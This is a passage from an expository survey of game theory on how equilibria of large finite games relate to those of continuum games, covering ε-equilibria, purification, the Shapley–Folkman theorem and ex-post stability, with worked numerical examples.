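Green (1984), in *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition*, defined when a sequence of finite games with more and more players converges to a nonatomic game, and gave conditions under which limits of their equilibria are equilibria of the limit game. Hildenbrand and Mertens had proved a similar result for exchange economies in 1972, and Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik for market games in 1980. Housman (1988), in *Infinite Player Noncooperative Games and the Continuity of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence*, showed that for convex and equicontinuous games, limits of equilibria are equilibria and the reverse nearly holds.

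The balancing game from the previous section is an exception, since its finite versions have exact pure equilibria and its continuum version has none. The equilibrium inequalities still hold in the limit, but no pure strategy profile of the continuum game induces the limiting distribution. Khan, Rath, Sun and Yu prove that a saturated player space is necessary and sufficient to solve this problem, for both the existence and the convergence of equilibria.

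### An even split that finite games cannot match

Carmona's *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players* (2004) gives a simple example of an equilibrium that is exact only in the limit. Each player chooses a or b and receives a payoff equal to the share of players who made the same choice. With a continuum of players, there are three equilibrium outcomes: all choose a, all choose b, or half choose each.

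If 2n players split evenly, each earns 1/2. A player who switches joins n others, so the new side's share of the players becomes (n + 1)/(2n) and the player gains 1/(2n). The even split is therefore a 1/(2n)-equilibrium but not an exact one for any n. With a hundred players, the gain is 0.01 on a payoff of 0.5. In an uneven split, a player on the smaller side gains even more by switching. For every n, only the two unanimous outcomes are exact pure equilibria, so no sequence of exact pure equilibria approaches the even split.

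The answer is different if players can randomize. If each player chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, the others are equally likely to favour either side, so nobody can gain by doing anything else. This is an exact equilibrium for any number of players, and in a large game the share on each side is almost certain to be close to one half. Carmona considers only pure strategies, and the pure strategies that result from the coin tosses are usually not an exact equilibrium, because some players are in the minority and would like to switch.

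The even split is also more fragile than the small gain suggests. If k players have already moved from b to a, the next one gains (2k + 1)/(2n). With a hundred players the successive gains are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, so a few players who act on a gain of 0.01 can start a shift towards unanimity.

If people prefer the less crowded choice, the difficulty largely disappears. In the two-road game from the first section, the travel time is twice the share of drivers on the narrow road and equals the share on the wide one. With n drivers, k of them on the narrow road, nobody wants to switch if

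(n − 2)/3 ≤ k ≤ (n + 1)/3.

The two limits differ by exactly 1, so there is always a whole number between them. With a hundred drivers, 33 take the narrow road. Their trip takes 0.66 and the trip on the wide road takes 0.67, while a driver who switched roads would take 0.68. As n grows, the share on the narrow road tends to 1/3, the equilibrium with a continuum of drivers. In *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, Milchtaich (2000) proves a general version for games in which an action's payoff falls as more people choose it. Apart from exceptional cases, the equilibria of ever larger replicas converge to the single equilibrium of the limit game.

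A finite game may have no exact pure equilibrium when some players want to match the majority and others want to differ from it. In *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, Carmona and Podczeck (2021) construct such a game with 2n players, in which only the actions 0 and 1 can be best replies. Half of the players are conformists, who prefer the action most of the others choose, and half are contrarians, who prefer the other action.

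In a pure equilibrium two conformists cannot choose differently, because the one choosing 0 sees more 1s among the others than the one choosing 1 does. If all the conformists choose 0, each contrarian sees a majority of 0s and chooses 1. Each conformist then sees n players choosing 1 and only n − 1 choosing 0, and wants to switch. The same argument rules out all the conformists choosing 1, so the finite game has no pure equilibrium. The continuum version has an equilibrium in which half of each group chooses each action. If n is even, the players in the finite game can split the same way, and nobody then gains more than 1/(4n − 2) by switching.

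### When approximate equilibria are enough

Carmona's theorem covers all these cases. It concerns sequences of finite games whose players are drawn from the continuum, each keeping their payoff function and chosen action. As the number of players grows, the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions must approach that of the continuum game. Carmona proves that a pure strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium of the continuum game if and only if, for some such sequence, the drawn players' actions form an (ε, ε)-equilibrium of each finite game, with ε tending to zero as the number of players grows.

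The limiting argument above proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, we take a player whose action is best against the shares in the continuum game. The shares in the finite game differ slightly, which can lower the payoff of that action and raise the payoff of an alternative. Switching to the alternative then moves the shares by at most another 1/N. If payoffs respond smoothly to the shares, all three effects are small, so the player's action is close to a best reply.

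Some players' payoffs may respond very sharply to others' actions, though, so the theorem allows a fraction ε of players to be far from their best reply. For example, suppose each player t between 0 and 1 earns nothing from action a and the smaller of 1 and |x − 1/2|/t from action b, where x is the share of players choosing a. With a continuum of players, it is an equilibrium for players with t ≤ 1/2 to choose a and the rest b, since x is then exactly 1/2 and both actions earn nothing.

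With an odd number N of evenly spaced players, one more player chooses a than b, so x differs from 1/2 by 1/(2N). It still differs by that amount after any one of the a-players switches. However large N is, the player nearest zero would gain 1 by switching to b, the next 1/3, the next 1/5, and so on, so the profile is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. But only 50 players can gain more than 0.01. Once there are more than 5,000 players, those 50 are less than 1% of the total, and the profile is a (0.01, 0.01)-equilibrium.

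Carmona gives two conditions under which plain ε-equilibrium is enough, so that no player need be far from a best reply.

- **The payoffs are equicontinuous.** The shared bound rules out players like those near zero in the example.
- **There are finitely many actions.** A suitable draw can then avoid the sensitive players. In the example, leave out everyone below 1/√N and draw others who also choose a in their place. The shares do not change, and nobody can gain more than 1/(2√N). With infinitely many actions, the substitutes may have to choose slightly different actions, and this may be enough to upset the sensitive players who remain.

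Under equicontinuity the result holds for every sequence of draws that approaches the continuum game, not just for a well-chosen one. An equilibrium of the continuum game allows a set of players of weight zero not to play best replies, and every draw might include one of them, so Carmona first switches those players to best replies. This correction is unnecessary for (ε, ε)-equilibrium, because those players become a negligible share of the draw.

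The theorem can also show that a profile is not an equilibrium. Suppose that in the game with the even split, a quarter of the players choose a and the rest choose b. In any large finite version, each a-player earns 1/4 and would earn slightly more than 3/4 by switching to b. A quarter of the players could therefore each gain more than 1/2, so the profile is not an equilibrium of the continuum game. When there are finitely many actions and payoff functions, this kind of counting can replace measure theory.

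### Existence with a continuum and with many players

The results so far take an equilibrium of the continuum game as given. The 2008 paper by Carmona and Podczeck connects the question of whether one exists to the same question for finite games. Take any class of continuous payoff functions and any compact set of actions. They prove that these two statements are equivalent:

1. Every continuum game with payoffs from the class has an equilibrium distribution that uses only actions in the compact set.
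2. For every equicontinuous family of payoffs from the class and every positive ε, there are a finite list of actions in the compact set and a number N such that every game with at least N players from the family has a pure ε-equilibrium using only the listed actions.

Both statements are true for some classes of payoffs and false for others, so the theorem is not trivial. If all continuous payoffs are allowed, both are true exactly when the whole set of possible actions is compact.

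Suppose the players use m different actions in equilibrium, and the finite game with n players has the same mix of payoff functions as the continuum game. The proof shows that the finite game then has an ε-equilibrium, where ε is twice the most that payoffs can change when the distribution of actions moves by (m² + 1)/n. For the game with the even split and 1,000 players, this gives 2 × 5/1,000 = 0.01. The actual gain from switching is 0.001, so the bound is loose, but it applies to any equicontinuous family.

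Carmona and Podczeck give two examples of what goes wrong if the statements no longer refer to a compact set. In one, each player chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives it as a payoff. There is no largest such number, so neither the continuum game nor any finite game has an exact equilibrium. But if everyone chooses 1 − ε, nobody can gain as much as ε by switching. Approximate equilibria of finite games therefore do not guarantee an exact equilibrium with a continuum of players.

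In the other example, each player has a favourite number, which can be any real number, and loses more the further their choice is from it, up to a limit. Everyone choosing their favourite is an exact equilibrium with any number of players, finite or infinite. But for any finite list of actions, some player's favourite can be far from everything on it, so no single finite list works for all large games.

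### Few players with infinitely many actions

A game can also be infinite because its players have infinitely many actions. A Cournot firm can choose any output in an interval, and a bidder at an auction can name any sum. To analyse such a game on a computer, one replaces the interval with a finite grid, and the question is again whether the equilibria of the finite game match those of the original.

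*Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy spaces. Their earlier theorem on long finite games is similar, but uses shorter games instead of games with smaller strategy spaces. Carmona takes their work to show a general principle that one can find all the equilibria of a limit game only by taking limits of ε-equilibria of the games that approach it.

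*Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) proves a result of this kind for games with finitely many players, compact action sets, and bounded, measurable payoffs, which may be discontinuous. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game, pure or mixed, is a limit of ε-equilibria of finite versions of the game, with ε tending to zero. It is also a limit of exact equilibria if the payoffs of the finite versions may differ slightly from the original ones.

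1. **Sample from the equilibrium.** Let Vᵢ be player i's equilibrium payoff. Almost every action that the player's lottery can produce earns exactly Vᵢ against the others' lotteries, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. Draw m actions at random from each player's lottery, and let the player's new strategy be to pick one of these m with equal probability. The player's finite action set consists of the m draws and the first n points of a list that eventually fills the whole action set.

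2. **Bound the errors.** Replacing one draw among m changes any payoff by at most a multiple of 1/m. A standard inequality for averages of independent draws then implies that the chance of a given payoff being off by more than 1/n falls exponentially with m. The number of payoffs to check grows only in proportion to m. If m is large enough, the chances of error add up to less than 1, so at least one set of draws has no error above 1/n, and Dilmé fixes such a set.

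3. **Compare the actions.** Against these strategies, every drawn action earns at least Vᵢ − 1/n, and no available action earns more than Vᵢ + 1/n. The strategies are therefore a 2/n-equilibrium of the finite game with the original payoffs.

4. **Perturb the payoffs.** Give each drawn action a bonus of at most 2/n, just enough to raise its expected payoff to Vᵢ + 1/n. All the drawn actions now earn the same and nothing earns more, so the equilibrium is exact.

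With two players, payoffs between −1 and 1 and n = 10, the inequality requires about 3,900 draws per player to guarantee a 0.2-equilibrium. This is a worst-case figure for a method that ignores the game's structure, and a sensible grid would often need far fewer points.

In the first section, an exact equilibrium of the real game was an approximate equilibrium of a model with slightly wrong payoffs. The last step goes the other way, changing the payoffs slightly so that an approximate equilibrium becomes exact. This works because the equilibrium in the third step is well supported, meaning that every action in use earns close to the best possible payoff. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists, so it does not apply to Everett's penny game.

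Dilmé's counterexample shows that changing the payoffs is sometimes unavoidable, even when they are continuous. Two players each choose from 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or 0, or −1. A positive number x earns x² if the opponent chooses 1, loses 2x if the opponent chooses x/2, and earns nothing otherwise. The choices 0 and −1 always earn nothing. In one equilibrium both players choose each positive number x with probability x/4, and 0 and −1 with probability 1/4 each. The expected payoff from x is then

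x² · 1/4 − 2x · x/8 = 0,

so every action earns zero and nobody can gain.

In a finite version, each player has a smallest positive number to choose from. Suppose one player's smallest is x, and the opponent's is at least as large. The opponent then cannot choose x/2, so choosing x carries no risk and earns x² whenever the opponent chooses 1. In any equilibrium close to the original one, the opponent chooses 1 about a quarter of the time, so choosing x earns a positive amount on average. But the same player must also choose −1 about a quarter of the time, and −1 earns nothing, so it is not a best reply. No exact equilibrium of a fine enough finite version is therefore close to the original equilibrium.

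But the gain is tiny. If both lists stop at 1/1,024, the smallest number earns x²/4, or about 0.00000024. Setting the payoff of x² to zero for that one number restores an exact equilibrium.

### Equilibria that exist only because of the continuum

ε-equilibrium helps to justify equilibria of limit games, but some ε-equilibria look absurd. Carmona (2003), in *Nash and Limit Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, describes a game in which each player names a whole number from 1 to 10 and everyone is paid the average. In a continuum nobody can affect the average, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone names 1. With finitely many players, naming 10 is always strictly best. Everyone naming 1 is still a 9/N-equilibrium with N players, because a player who switches to 10 raises the average by only 9/N. With a thousand players, each would gain 0.009 by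 switching alone and 9 if everyone switched.

To exclude such cases, Carmona defines a *limit equilibrium* as a limit of exact pure equilibria of finite games whose players come from the continuum game. In the number game, the only limit equilibrium is for everyone to name 10. In the Cournot market without costs, any profile with an average output of 1 is an equilibrium with a continuum of firms, since the price is then zero. For example, half the firms could produce 2 and the rest nothing. With n firms, the only exact equilibrium is for each to produce n/(n + 1), so the only limit equilibrium is for every firm to produce 1. Carmona proves that, with finitely many actions, every strict equilibrium, in which almost all players strictly prefer their own action, is a limit equilibrium. The second road game in the previous section, where drivers live at different distances from the narrow road,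 has a strict equilibrium.

Limit equilibria need not exist, and finding them requires solving the finite games. Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, propose a refinement that avoids both problems. Each player in the continuum believes that they have a small weight ε and that all the others together have weight 1 − ε. A *strategic equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these modified games as ε tends to zero. Under standard assumptions one exists, at least as a distribution, and it is always a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

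One of their applications is an election in which parties receive seats in proportion to their votes, and voters care only about the seats. With a continuum of voters, any pattern of voting is an equilibrium, including one in which nobody votes and one in which all left-wing voters support the far right. A voter who imagines that their vote has a little weight strictly prefers to give it to their favourite party. If voters do not all have the same favourite, the only strategic equilibrium is for almost everyone to vote for the party they like best.

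The two refinements can select different equilibria. In the game with the even split, a player who imagines having weight ε adds it to whichever side they choose, so the sides remain equally attractive and the even split is a strategic equilibrium. It is not a limit equilibrium, because in a finite game each player's side has one fewer other player than the opposite side. If the finite games allow lotteries, the even split does count as a limit equilibrium, since the coin-tossing equilibrium approaches it.

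Whether an equilibrium is an artefact also depends on how close the finite games must be to the continuum game. The 2021 paper by Carmona and Podczeck, like Dilmé, allows payoffs in the finite games to differ slightly from those in the continuum game. It assumes that payoffs are smooth, that actions can vary continuously, that the others' actions matter only through finitely many averages, and that best replies are never at the edge of the action set. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium of every continuum game is a limit of exact, strict pure equilibria of nearby finite games, so none is an artefact. The paper also shows that large finite games have such equilibria except near special continuum games, so its example with conformists and contrarians is exceptional.

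The number game does not meet these assumptions, because its players are indifferent between all actions, including those at the edge. But a slight change in payoffs makes its absurd equilibrium exact. Suppose each step up in the number a player names also lowers their payoff by 0.002. With a thousand players, a player's own share of the benefit from that step is only 0.001, so naming 1 is strictly best for everyone. Everyone naming 1 is therefore implausible only if the loss per step is smaller than this share, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the loss is larger, everyone in a large group would name 1, which is the outcome that the refinement discards.

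## Pure strategies in large finite games

Suppose N matchers play matching pennies against N mismatchers, and everyone shows heads or tails at the same time. A matcher earns the share of mismatchers who show the same side, and a mismatcher earns the share of matchers who show the opposite side. With N = 1 this is ordinary matching pennies, except that the payoffs are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, a short survey by Ehud Kalai (2006), opens with this game.

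Everybody tossing a fair coin is an exact equilibrium for every N. If N is odd, however, the game has no exact pure equilibrium. The mismatchers cannot split evenly, so a majority of them shows one side, say heads. Every matcher then earns strictly more from heads, so in equilibrium all the matchers show heads. But then every mismatcher earns strictly more from tails, which contradicts the majority for heads. The same argument rules out a majority for tails.

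Suppose both groups split as evenly as possible, with (N + 1)/2 players on one side and (N − 1)/2 on the other. A player on the worse side earns (N − 1)/(2N) and could earn (N + 1)/(2N) by switching, a gain of 1/N. Nobody can gain more, so the split is a pure 1/N-equilibrium. With 101 players in each group, the gain is about 0.01 on a payoff of about 0.5. No pure profile achieves a smaller ε, because the two sides of an odd group always differ by at least one player, so any player who can gain by switching can gain at least 1/N.

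Having many players does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. Carmona (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, points out that if any number of people play matching pennies in separate pairs, no pure profile comes close to equilibrium. Cartwright and Wooders (2003), in *On Equilibrium in Pure Strategies in Games with Many Players*, recast the crowd game as a housing problem in which poor households want to live near rich ones and rich households want to avoid poor ones. Suppose there are a million poor households, one rich household and two districts. Unless all the poor live in the rich household's district, one of them can gain 1 by moving there. If they all do, the rich household can gain 1 by leaving. The game has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1 because a single household determines everybody else's payoff.

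### The Shapley–Folkman theorem

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a single player's pure choices give only 0 or 1, and the player needs a lottery to get an expected value in between. The total for 101 players can be any whole number from 0 to 101, so its gaps of 1 are small compared with its range. If all 101 players toss fair coins, the expected number of heads is 50.5. The expected number is the same if fifty players show heads, fifty show tails and one tosses a coin, so only one player needs a lottery.

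The Shapley–Folkman theorem generalises this to sums of sets in a space with d dimensions. The convex hull of a set contains all mixtures of its points. Any point in the sum of the convex hulls is also a sum in which all but at most d of the sets contribute one of their original points. This limit does not depend on the number of sets, so the sum of many nonconvex sets is nearly convex relative to its size. If players choose among m actions, the head counts have m − 1 dimensions, because the last count follows from the others. In a nonatomic game the few exceptional players have no weight, which is why Schmeidler's pure equilibrium can be exact.

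Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved the theorem in the 1960s. Ross Starr published it in 1969, in an article on markets whose traders have nonconvex preferences, like the people who want a flat in either of two cities. Starr first treated these traders as if they liked mixtures. The altered market has a competitive equilibrium, though it may give someone half a flat in each city. By the theorem, all but a few traders can exchange their mixture for a bundle they really want at the same prices, without changing total demand. The number of exceptions is at most the number of goods, however many traders there are.

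Azrieli and Shmaya's *Lipschitz Games* (2011) applies the same idea to anonymous games. Let δ be the most that any player's payoff can change when one opponent switches strategy.

1. **Allow fractions of players.** Extend the payoffs to fractional head counts, keeping the limit δ, so that a player who chooses heads with probability 1/2 counts as half a player on each side. The extended game has an equilibrium by Nash's argument, and in it players use only actions that are best against the fractional counts.
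2. **Round.** By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, all but m − 1 players can replace their lottery with one of the actions in it, leaving the head counts unchanged. The remaining m − 1 players pick any action from their own lotteries.
3. **Add up the errors.** The rounding changes the counts that each player faces by no more than if m opponents had switched. This can lower the payoff of the player's action by mδ and raise that of an alternative by mδ, so nobody can gain more than 2mδ.

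Every anonymous game therefore has a pure 2mδ-equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had proved a similar result in 2007 with an error that grew with the square of m, and had conjectured that the error could be made proportional to m.

### Rashid's theorem and its missing condition

Salim Rashid introduced the Shapley–Folkman theorem to this field in 1983. His result concerns games with finitely many actions in which a player's payoff depends on their own strategy and the average choice of the others. As Cartwright and Wooders summarise it, near any Nash equilibrium of a large enough game there is an approximate equilibrium in which at most K players use mixed strategies, where K is the number of actions.

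Carmona (2004), in *On Purification of Nash Equilibria of Large Games*, showed that Rashid's result is false as stated. The payoff functions must also be equicontinuous, that is, share one bound on how steep they are. The paper on existence contains a counterexample that uses the conformists and contrarians of the previous section. Let n be even, with half the players of each kind, and let s be the share of a player's opponents who choose action 1. A conformist earns s − 1/2 from action 1 and 1/2 − s from action 2, and a contrarian earns the reverse.

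Each player has n − 1 opponents, which is an odd number, so s differs from 1/2 by at least 1/(2(n − 1)). A player who is not playing a best reply can therefore gain at least 1/(n − 1) by switching, and every pure profile has such a player. If all payoffs are multiplied by n − 1, some player can always gain at least 1, so the game has no pure ε-equilibrium for ε below 1, however many players it has. Carmona uses a factor at least this large, chosen so that the result holds even if almost a quarter of the players randomise.

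The largest payoffs now grow with n, but the argument for pure strategies still works if we cap the payoffs at 1 and −1. A player on the wrong side then earns −1/2 or less and could earn 1/2 or more by switching, so the gain is still at least 1. The problem is that the payoffs become steeper as the game grows. Rounding moves s by only about 1/n, but in this game that is enough to turn a good action into a bad one. With the original payoffs, which are equicontinuous, δ is 1/(n − 1) and the theorem for anonymous games guarantees a pure 4/(n − 1)-equilibrium. When n is a multiple of 4, splitting each group evenly gives a pure 1/(n − 1)-equilibrium.

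With the condition in place, Carmona proves a version for payoffs that depend on the whole distribution of the others' strategies and not just on their average. For every ε, all large enough games from an equicontinuous family have an ε-equilibrium in which fewer than a fraction ε of the players randomise. This ε-equilibrium need not resemble a given mixed equilibrium. In one of Carmona's examples, every player's payoff is 1 if all the others toss fair coins and 0 if most of them choose definite actions. Every strategy profile is then an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone tosses a coin, but no nearly pure profile gives payoffs close to 1. The example requires payoffs that depend on how the others randomise rather than on what they end up doing, which is rare in applications.

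Cartwright and Wooders replace the Shapley–Folkman theorem with a rounding theorem of their own. For any mixed profile, there is a pure profile in which every player uses an action from their own lottery and the number of players on each action is the expected number rounded up or down. If a hundred drivers choose among three roads with equal probability, the expected number on each is about 33.3, and the rounded profile puts 33, 33 and 34 drivers on them. The error is less than one player per action, even with infinitely many actions, where the Shapley–Folkman theorem gives no useful bound.

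They apply it to games in which players have two kinds of attribute. *Crowding attributes*, such as being rich or poor, are what other players care about, while *taste attributes* determine what the player wants. The proof sorts players into finitely many groups with similar crowding attributes and rounds within each group. Players in the same group can have quite different tastes, because each keeps an action from their own lottery. The main assumption is that small changes in the proportion of each group choosing each action have small effects on payoffs. The housing game violates this assumption when there is only one rich household. Under the assumption, for any ε, every mixed profile of a large enough game has a pure counterpart that gives each player a payoff within ε of the original from every strategy. Unlike Azrieli and Shmaya, they do not calculate how large the game must be.

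### When it matters who does what

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on opponents' actions only through how many of them choose each action, so only a few totals have to be right. Azrieli and Shmaya also study games in which a player's payoff may depend on what particular opponents do. Their only restriction is that one opponent's change of action can alter a player's payoff by at most δ, the game's *Lipschitz constant*.

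If δ is at most ε/(2n), a pure ε-equilibrium is easy to find. Start from any pure profile and let everyone switch at once to a best reply to it. All the switches together change any payoff by less than ε/2, so the new actions are still within ε of the best. Azrieli and Shmaya's main theorem allows much more influence, up to

δ = ε/√(8n log(2mn)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium and draws an action for every player from their lottery. Because the draws are independent, they largely cancel out, and the payoff of any given action is unlikely to differ from its expected value by more than ε/2. With δ at this limit, the chance of such an error is below 1/(mn) for each player and action. There are mn combinations of player and action, so some draw has no such error anywhere, and that draw is a pure ε-equilibrium. Dilmé used the same method to find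 finite versions of infinite games.

The table gives the largest δ for which these theorems guarantee a pure 0.1-equilibrium. In the last two columns, each player has two actions.

| Players | Any game, any number of actions | Any game with two actions | Anonymous game with two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00039 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.0000091 | 0.025 |

The limit for general games is nearly the best possible, since Azrieli and Shmaya construct two-action games with δ of at most 60/√n that have no pure 1/3-equilibrium. The construction can be pictured as a square board of lights with k rows and k columns, where each row and each column has a player who can reverse all its lights. Row players want their lights on and column players want theirs off, and payoffs depend on the difference between the numbers of lights on and off in the player's line, up to a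 cap. If the starting pattern is random, it is very likely that, whatever the row players do, more than a third of the columns will be clearly unbalanced. The players of these columns can make sure that most of their lights are off, which leaves some row player with too many lights off and a large gain from switching.

In the crowd game, splitting the mismatchers evenly makes every matcher nearly indifferent. Here each column player weighs the row players differently, and no single choice of actions by the row players balances all the columns. The continuum game in which players compare themselves with everyone younger lacks a pure equilibrium for a similar reason.

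The theorem applies to networks in which people care about the average choice of their neighbours. If a person's payoff is the share of neighbours whose action they match, one neighbour among d can change it by 1/d. In a population of a million with two actions, the theorem guarantees a pure 0.1-equilibrium only if everyone has at least 110,000 neighbours. Friendship networks are much sparser, so they may have approximate pure equilibria, but this theorem does not establish it.

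### Outcomes that survive disclosure

The even split in the crowd game does not determine who should show heads and who should show tails. Kalai's result avoids this problem because the players only have to play their mixed equilibrium, and the actions they draw will probably form an approximate equilibrium. Kalai calls this *self-purification*.

Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, defines an equilibrium as (ε, ρ) *ex-post Nash* if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, nobody could gain more than ε by changing their action after seeing what everyone did. In the crowd game, let X be the share of mismatchers who show heads when everyone tosses a fair coin. A matcher who showed the less popular side can gain 2|X − 1/2| by switching, so a matcher can gain more than ε only if X is more than ε/2 away from 1/2. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance that the average of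 N independent yes-or-no outcomes misses its expected value by more than t:

Pr(|X − 1/2| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t²N).

With t = ε/2, the right-hand side is 2·exp(−Nε²/2). The same bound applies to the mismatchers, who can gain if the matchers are unbalanced. The probability that anyone at all can gain more than ε is therefore at most

4·exp(−Nε²/2).

For ε = 0.1, the bound is 2.7 per cent with N = 1,000 and 0.018 per cent with N = 2,000. The bound is loose, since the actual probability with N = 1,000 is about 0.3 per cent. With N = 100, the bound is above 1, so it is useless, and the actual probability is 47 per cent.

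Random play is less accurate than a planned split, but nobody has to assign the roles. With 1,000 players in each group, the coin tosses typically leave an imbalance that allows gains of about 0.025. A planned split allows no gains with 1,000 players in each group, and gains of 0.001 with 1,001.

Kalai's theorem also covers Bayesian games, in which each player privately learns something about themselves, their *type*, before choosing. A Bayesian equilibrium gives each type a strategy that is best on average, given the probabilities of the other players' types. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many types and actions, that types are independent, that payoffs are equicontinuous, and that other players affect a player's payoff only through the proportion of them with each combination of type and action. For any ε there are constants A and B, with B below 1, such that every equilibrium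 of every n-player game in the family is (ε, ABⁿ) ex-post Nash. Ex-post here means after everyone's type, as well as their action, is disclosed.

In one of Kalai's examples, people choose between two kinds of computer, and each person is equally likely to prefer either. They earn 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others they match. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose their favourite. With two players, they often regret their choice, because a player who didn't match the other could have earned 0.9 instead of 0.1 by switching. With 1,001 players, someone regrets their choice only if more than 55.6 per cent of the others chose the other computer, which happens about once in two thousand games.

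Players can reach an approximate equilibrium without working out an equilibrium of the finite game. Chen and colleagues prove that if each player draws an action from the lottery they would use in the continuum game, then, under a continuity condition, the resulting actions form an approximate equilibrium with probability approaching 1 as the number of players grows. They suggest that drivers who pick at random among the routes a traffic app recommends behave roughly like this.

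Self-purification can fail in games that do have pure equilibria. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a town with one restaurant, where people enjoy dining out only if close to half of the others do so. In a town of a million, "close" means within about 340 people. Dining out is worth 1 in that range, and its value falls quickly to zero outside it, while staying at home is always worth about 1/2. It is an equilibrium for everyone to toss a coin, and the turnout then falls in the range about half the time. In almost every outcome somebody could gain about 1/2 by switching, because those at home would do better to go out if the turnout is in the range, and the diners would do better to stay at home if it isn't. Yet everyone staying at home is an exact pure equilibrium. The theorem for anonymous games applies because one person has little effect on the payoff, but Kalai's theorem doesn't, because the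 payoff changes far too steeply with the share of diners.

One well-informed player can have the same effect. In Kalai's "Match the Expert", one player knows which of two computers is better, and each player who chooses the better one earns 1. In one equilibrium, the others choose by tossing coins, but once they see the expert's choice, about half of them want to switch, however many players there are.

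### Changes in the order of play

If nobody wants to revise their action once everything is known, the order of moves should matter little. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proves that the equilibria of large simultaneous games remain approximate equilibria under sequential play, information leaks, commitments, announcements and repeated revisions. An analyst who knows the players and payoffs but not the exact rules of a market can therefore use these equilibria.

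Stability after full disclosure does not immediately imply stability after partial disclosure. A parent who declines to insure a child's car will probably not regret it once the outcome is known, since accidents are rare, but may well regret it on a night when the child is late home. Kalai (2002) gives a short argument to deal with this in *Large Robust Games*, a draft of the published article. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a player with partial information expects to gain more than ε + ζ by deviating, the player must assign probability greater than ζ to full information revealing a gain above ε. If such gains occur with overall probability ρ for each player, a given player is in this position with probability at most ρ/ζ, and the probability that at least one of n players is in it is at most nρ/ζ.

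Because of the factor n, it matters that ρ shrinks exponentially. The crowd game has 2N players. With ε = ζ = 0.1, the bound is about 7 when N = 2,000, so it guarantees nothing, but it falls to 0.07 per cent when N = 4,000. So in any version of the game with N = 4,000, it is very unlikely that anyone will ever expect to gain more than 0.2 by departing from their coin toss.

Kalai shows that these equilibria cannot always be subgame-perfect. Suppose that n women choose computers one after another, followed by n men, and that everyone wants to match the crowd but the women slightly prefer one make and the men the other. By backward induction, all of them choose the women's favourite. But everyone choosing the men's favourite is also a Nash equilibrium, because no woman gains by deviating alone. With one woman and one man, the woman can break this equilibrium by choosing her own favourite, since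 the man would rather match her. With a million of each, the first woman would have to count on about a million others to follow her.

### Private information instead of a crowd

Purification also has an older meaning, which does not require many players. Suppose the two players in ordinary matching pennies each notice the exact time they woke up, and show heads if it fell in the first half of a minute. Each player then chooses a definite action given what they know. But as long as the two times are unrelated, each still faces an opponent who is equally likely to show either side, so the result is an exact equilibrium.

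Radner and Robert Rosenthal proved in 1982 that players can imitate every mixed equilibrium of a finite game in this way if their observations are independent and no single observation has positive probability. In 1983 Aumann, Yitzhak Katznelson, Radner, Rosenthal and Benjamin Weiss published a version for observations that need not be independent, in which the imitation is only approximate.

These theorems explain how people can be unpredictable without consciously randomising. But after a game of matching pennies, one of the two players wishes they had shown the other side, whereas after a large game hardly anyone has much to regret. The large-game results also hold without private information, as Cartwright and Wooders emphasise.

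### When slightly different tastes restore exactness

The approximate equilibria in this section sometimes result from assuming that many players are identical. In the crowd game with N odd, we can instead give each player an extra 0.01 for showing the side they like, with the two sides as evenly liked as possible within each group. If everyone shows the side they like, a player on the worse side can gain 1/N from the crowd by switching but loses the 0.01. Once N is at least 101, every player would lose by switching, so this is an exact pure equilibrium.

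In the 2021 paper that contains the game of conformists and contrarians, Carmona and Podczeck prove a general result of this kind for smooth payoffs and continuously variable actions. They find an open and dense set of continuum games for which, if a sequence of ever larger finite games approaches a game in the set, all the finite games far enough along the sequence have exact and strict pure equilibria. "Dense" means that every continuum game has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and "open" means that a small enough change to a member leaves it in the set. Their companion paper has similar results for finitely many actions.

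The proof depends on how the average action responds to the average that players expect. In a typical continuum game, every player has a single best reply near equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the expected average. Equilibrium occurs where the expected and resulting averages are equal. If we plot one against the other, the curve typically crosses the line of equality at an angle instead of just touching it. In a large finite game, players face slightly different averages because each leaves out their own action, but this difference is too small to remove the crossing and only moves it a little. A fixed-point theorem then gives an exact equilibrium of the finite game.

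Carmona and Podczeck also value strictness for its own sake. When each player has only one best reply, a player who knows the average knows what to do. In the even split of identical players, an individual has no basis for choosing a side. Mas-Colell pointed out this weakness in market equilibria in 1977.

The result depends on the game being large compared with the differences in taste. If N is 99 in the crowd game, an imbalance of one player is worth 1/99, more than the 0.01 bonus for showing the side one likes. The majority in the other group then determines every player's best side, as it did without the bonus, and there is no pure equilibrium. The same is true for any bonus smaller than 1/99. For a fixed number of players, therefore, a game without a pure equilibrium can still lack one after a tiny change in payoffs, and an analyst who wants pure strategies in such a game has to accept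 an approximate equilibrium.

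## How far an epsilon-equilibrium can lie from an exact one

The definition of an ε-equilibrium limits how much each player can gain by deviating. It does not limit how far the players' behaviour may be from an exact equilibrium. A standard textbook game shows how large the distance can be. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1 + ε/2, 1 | 500, 500 |

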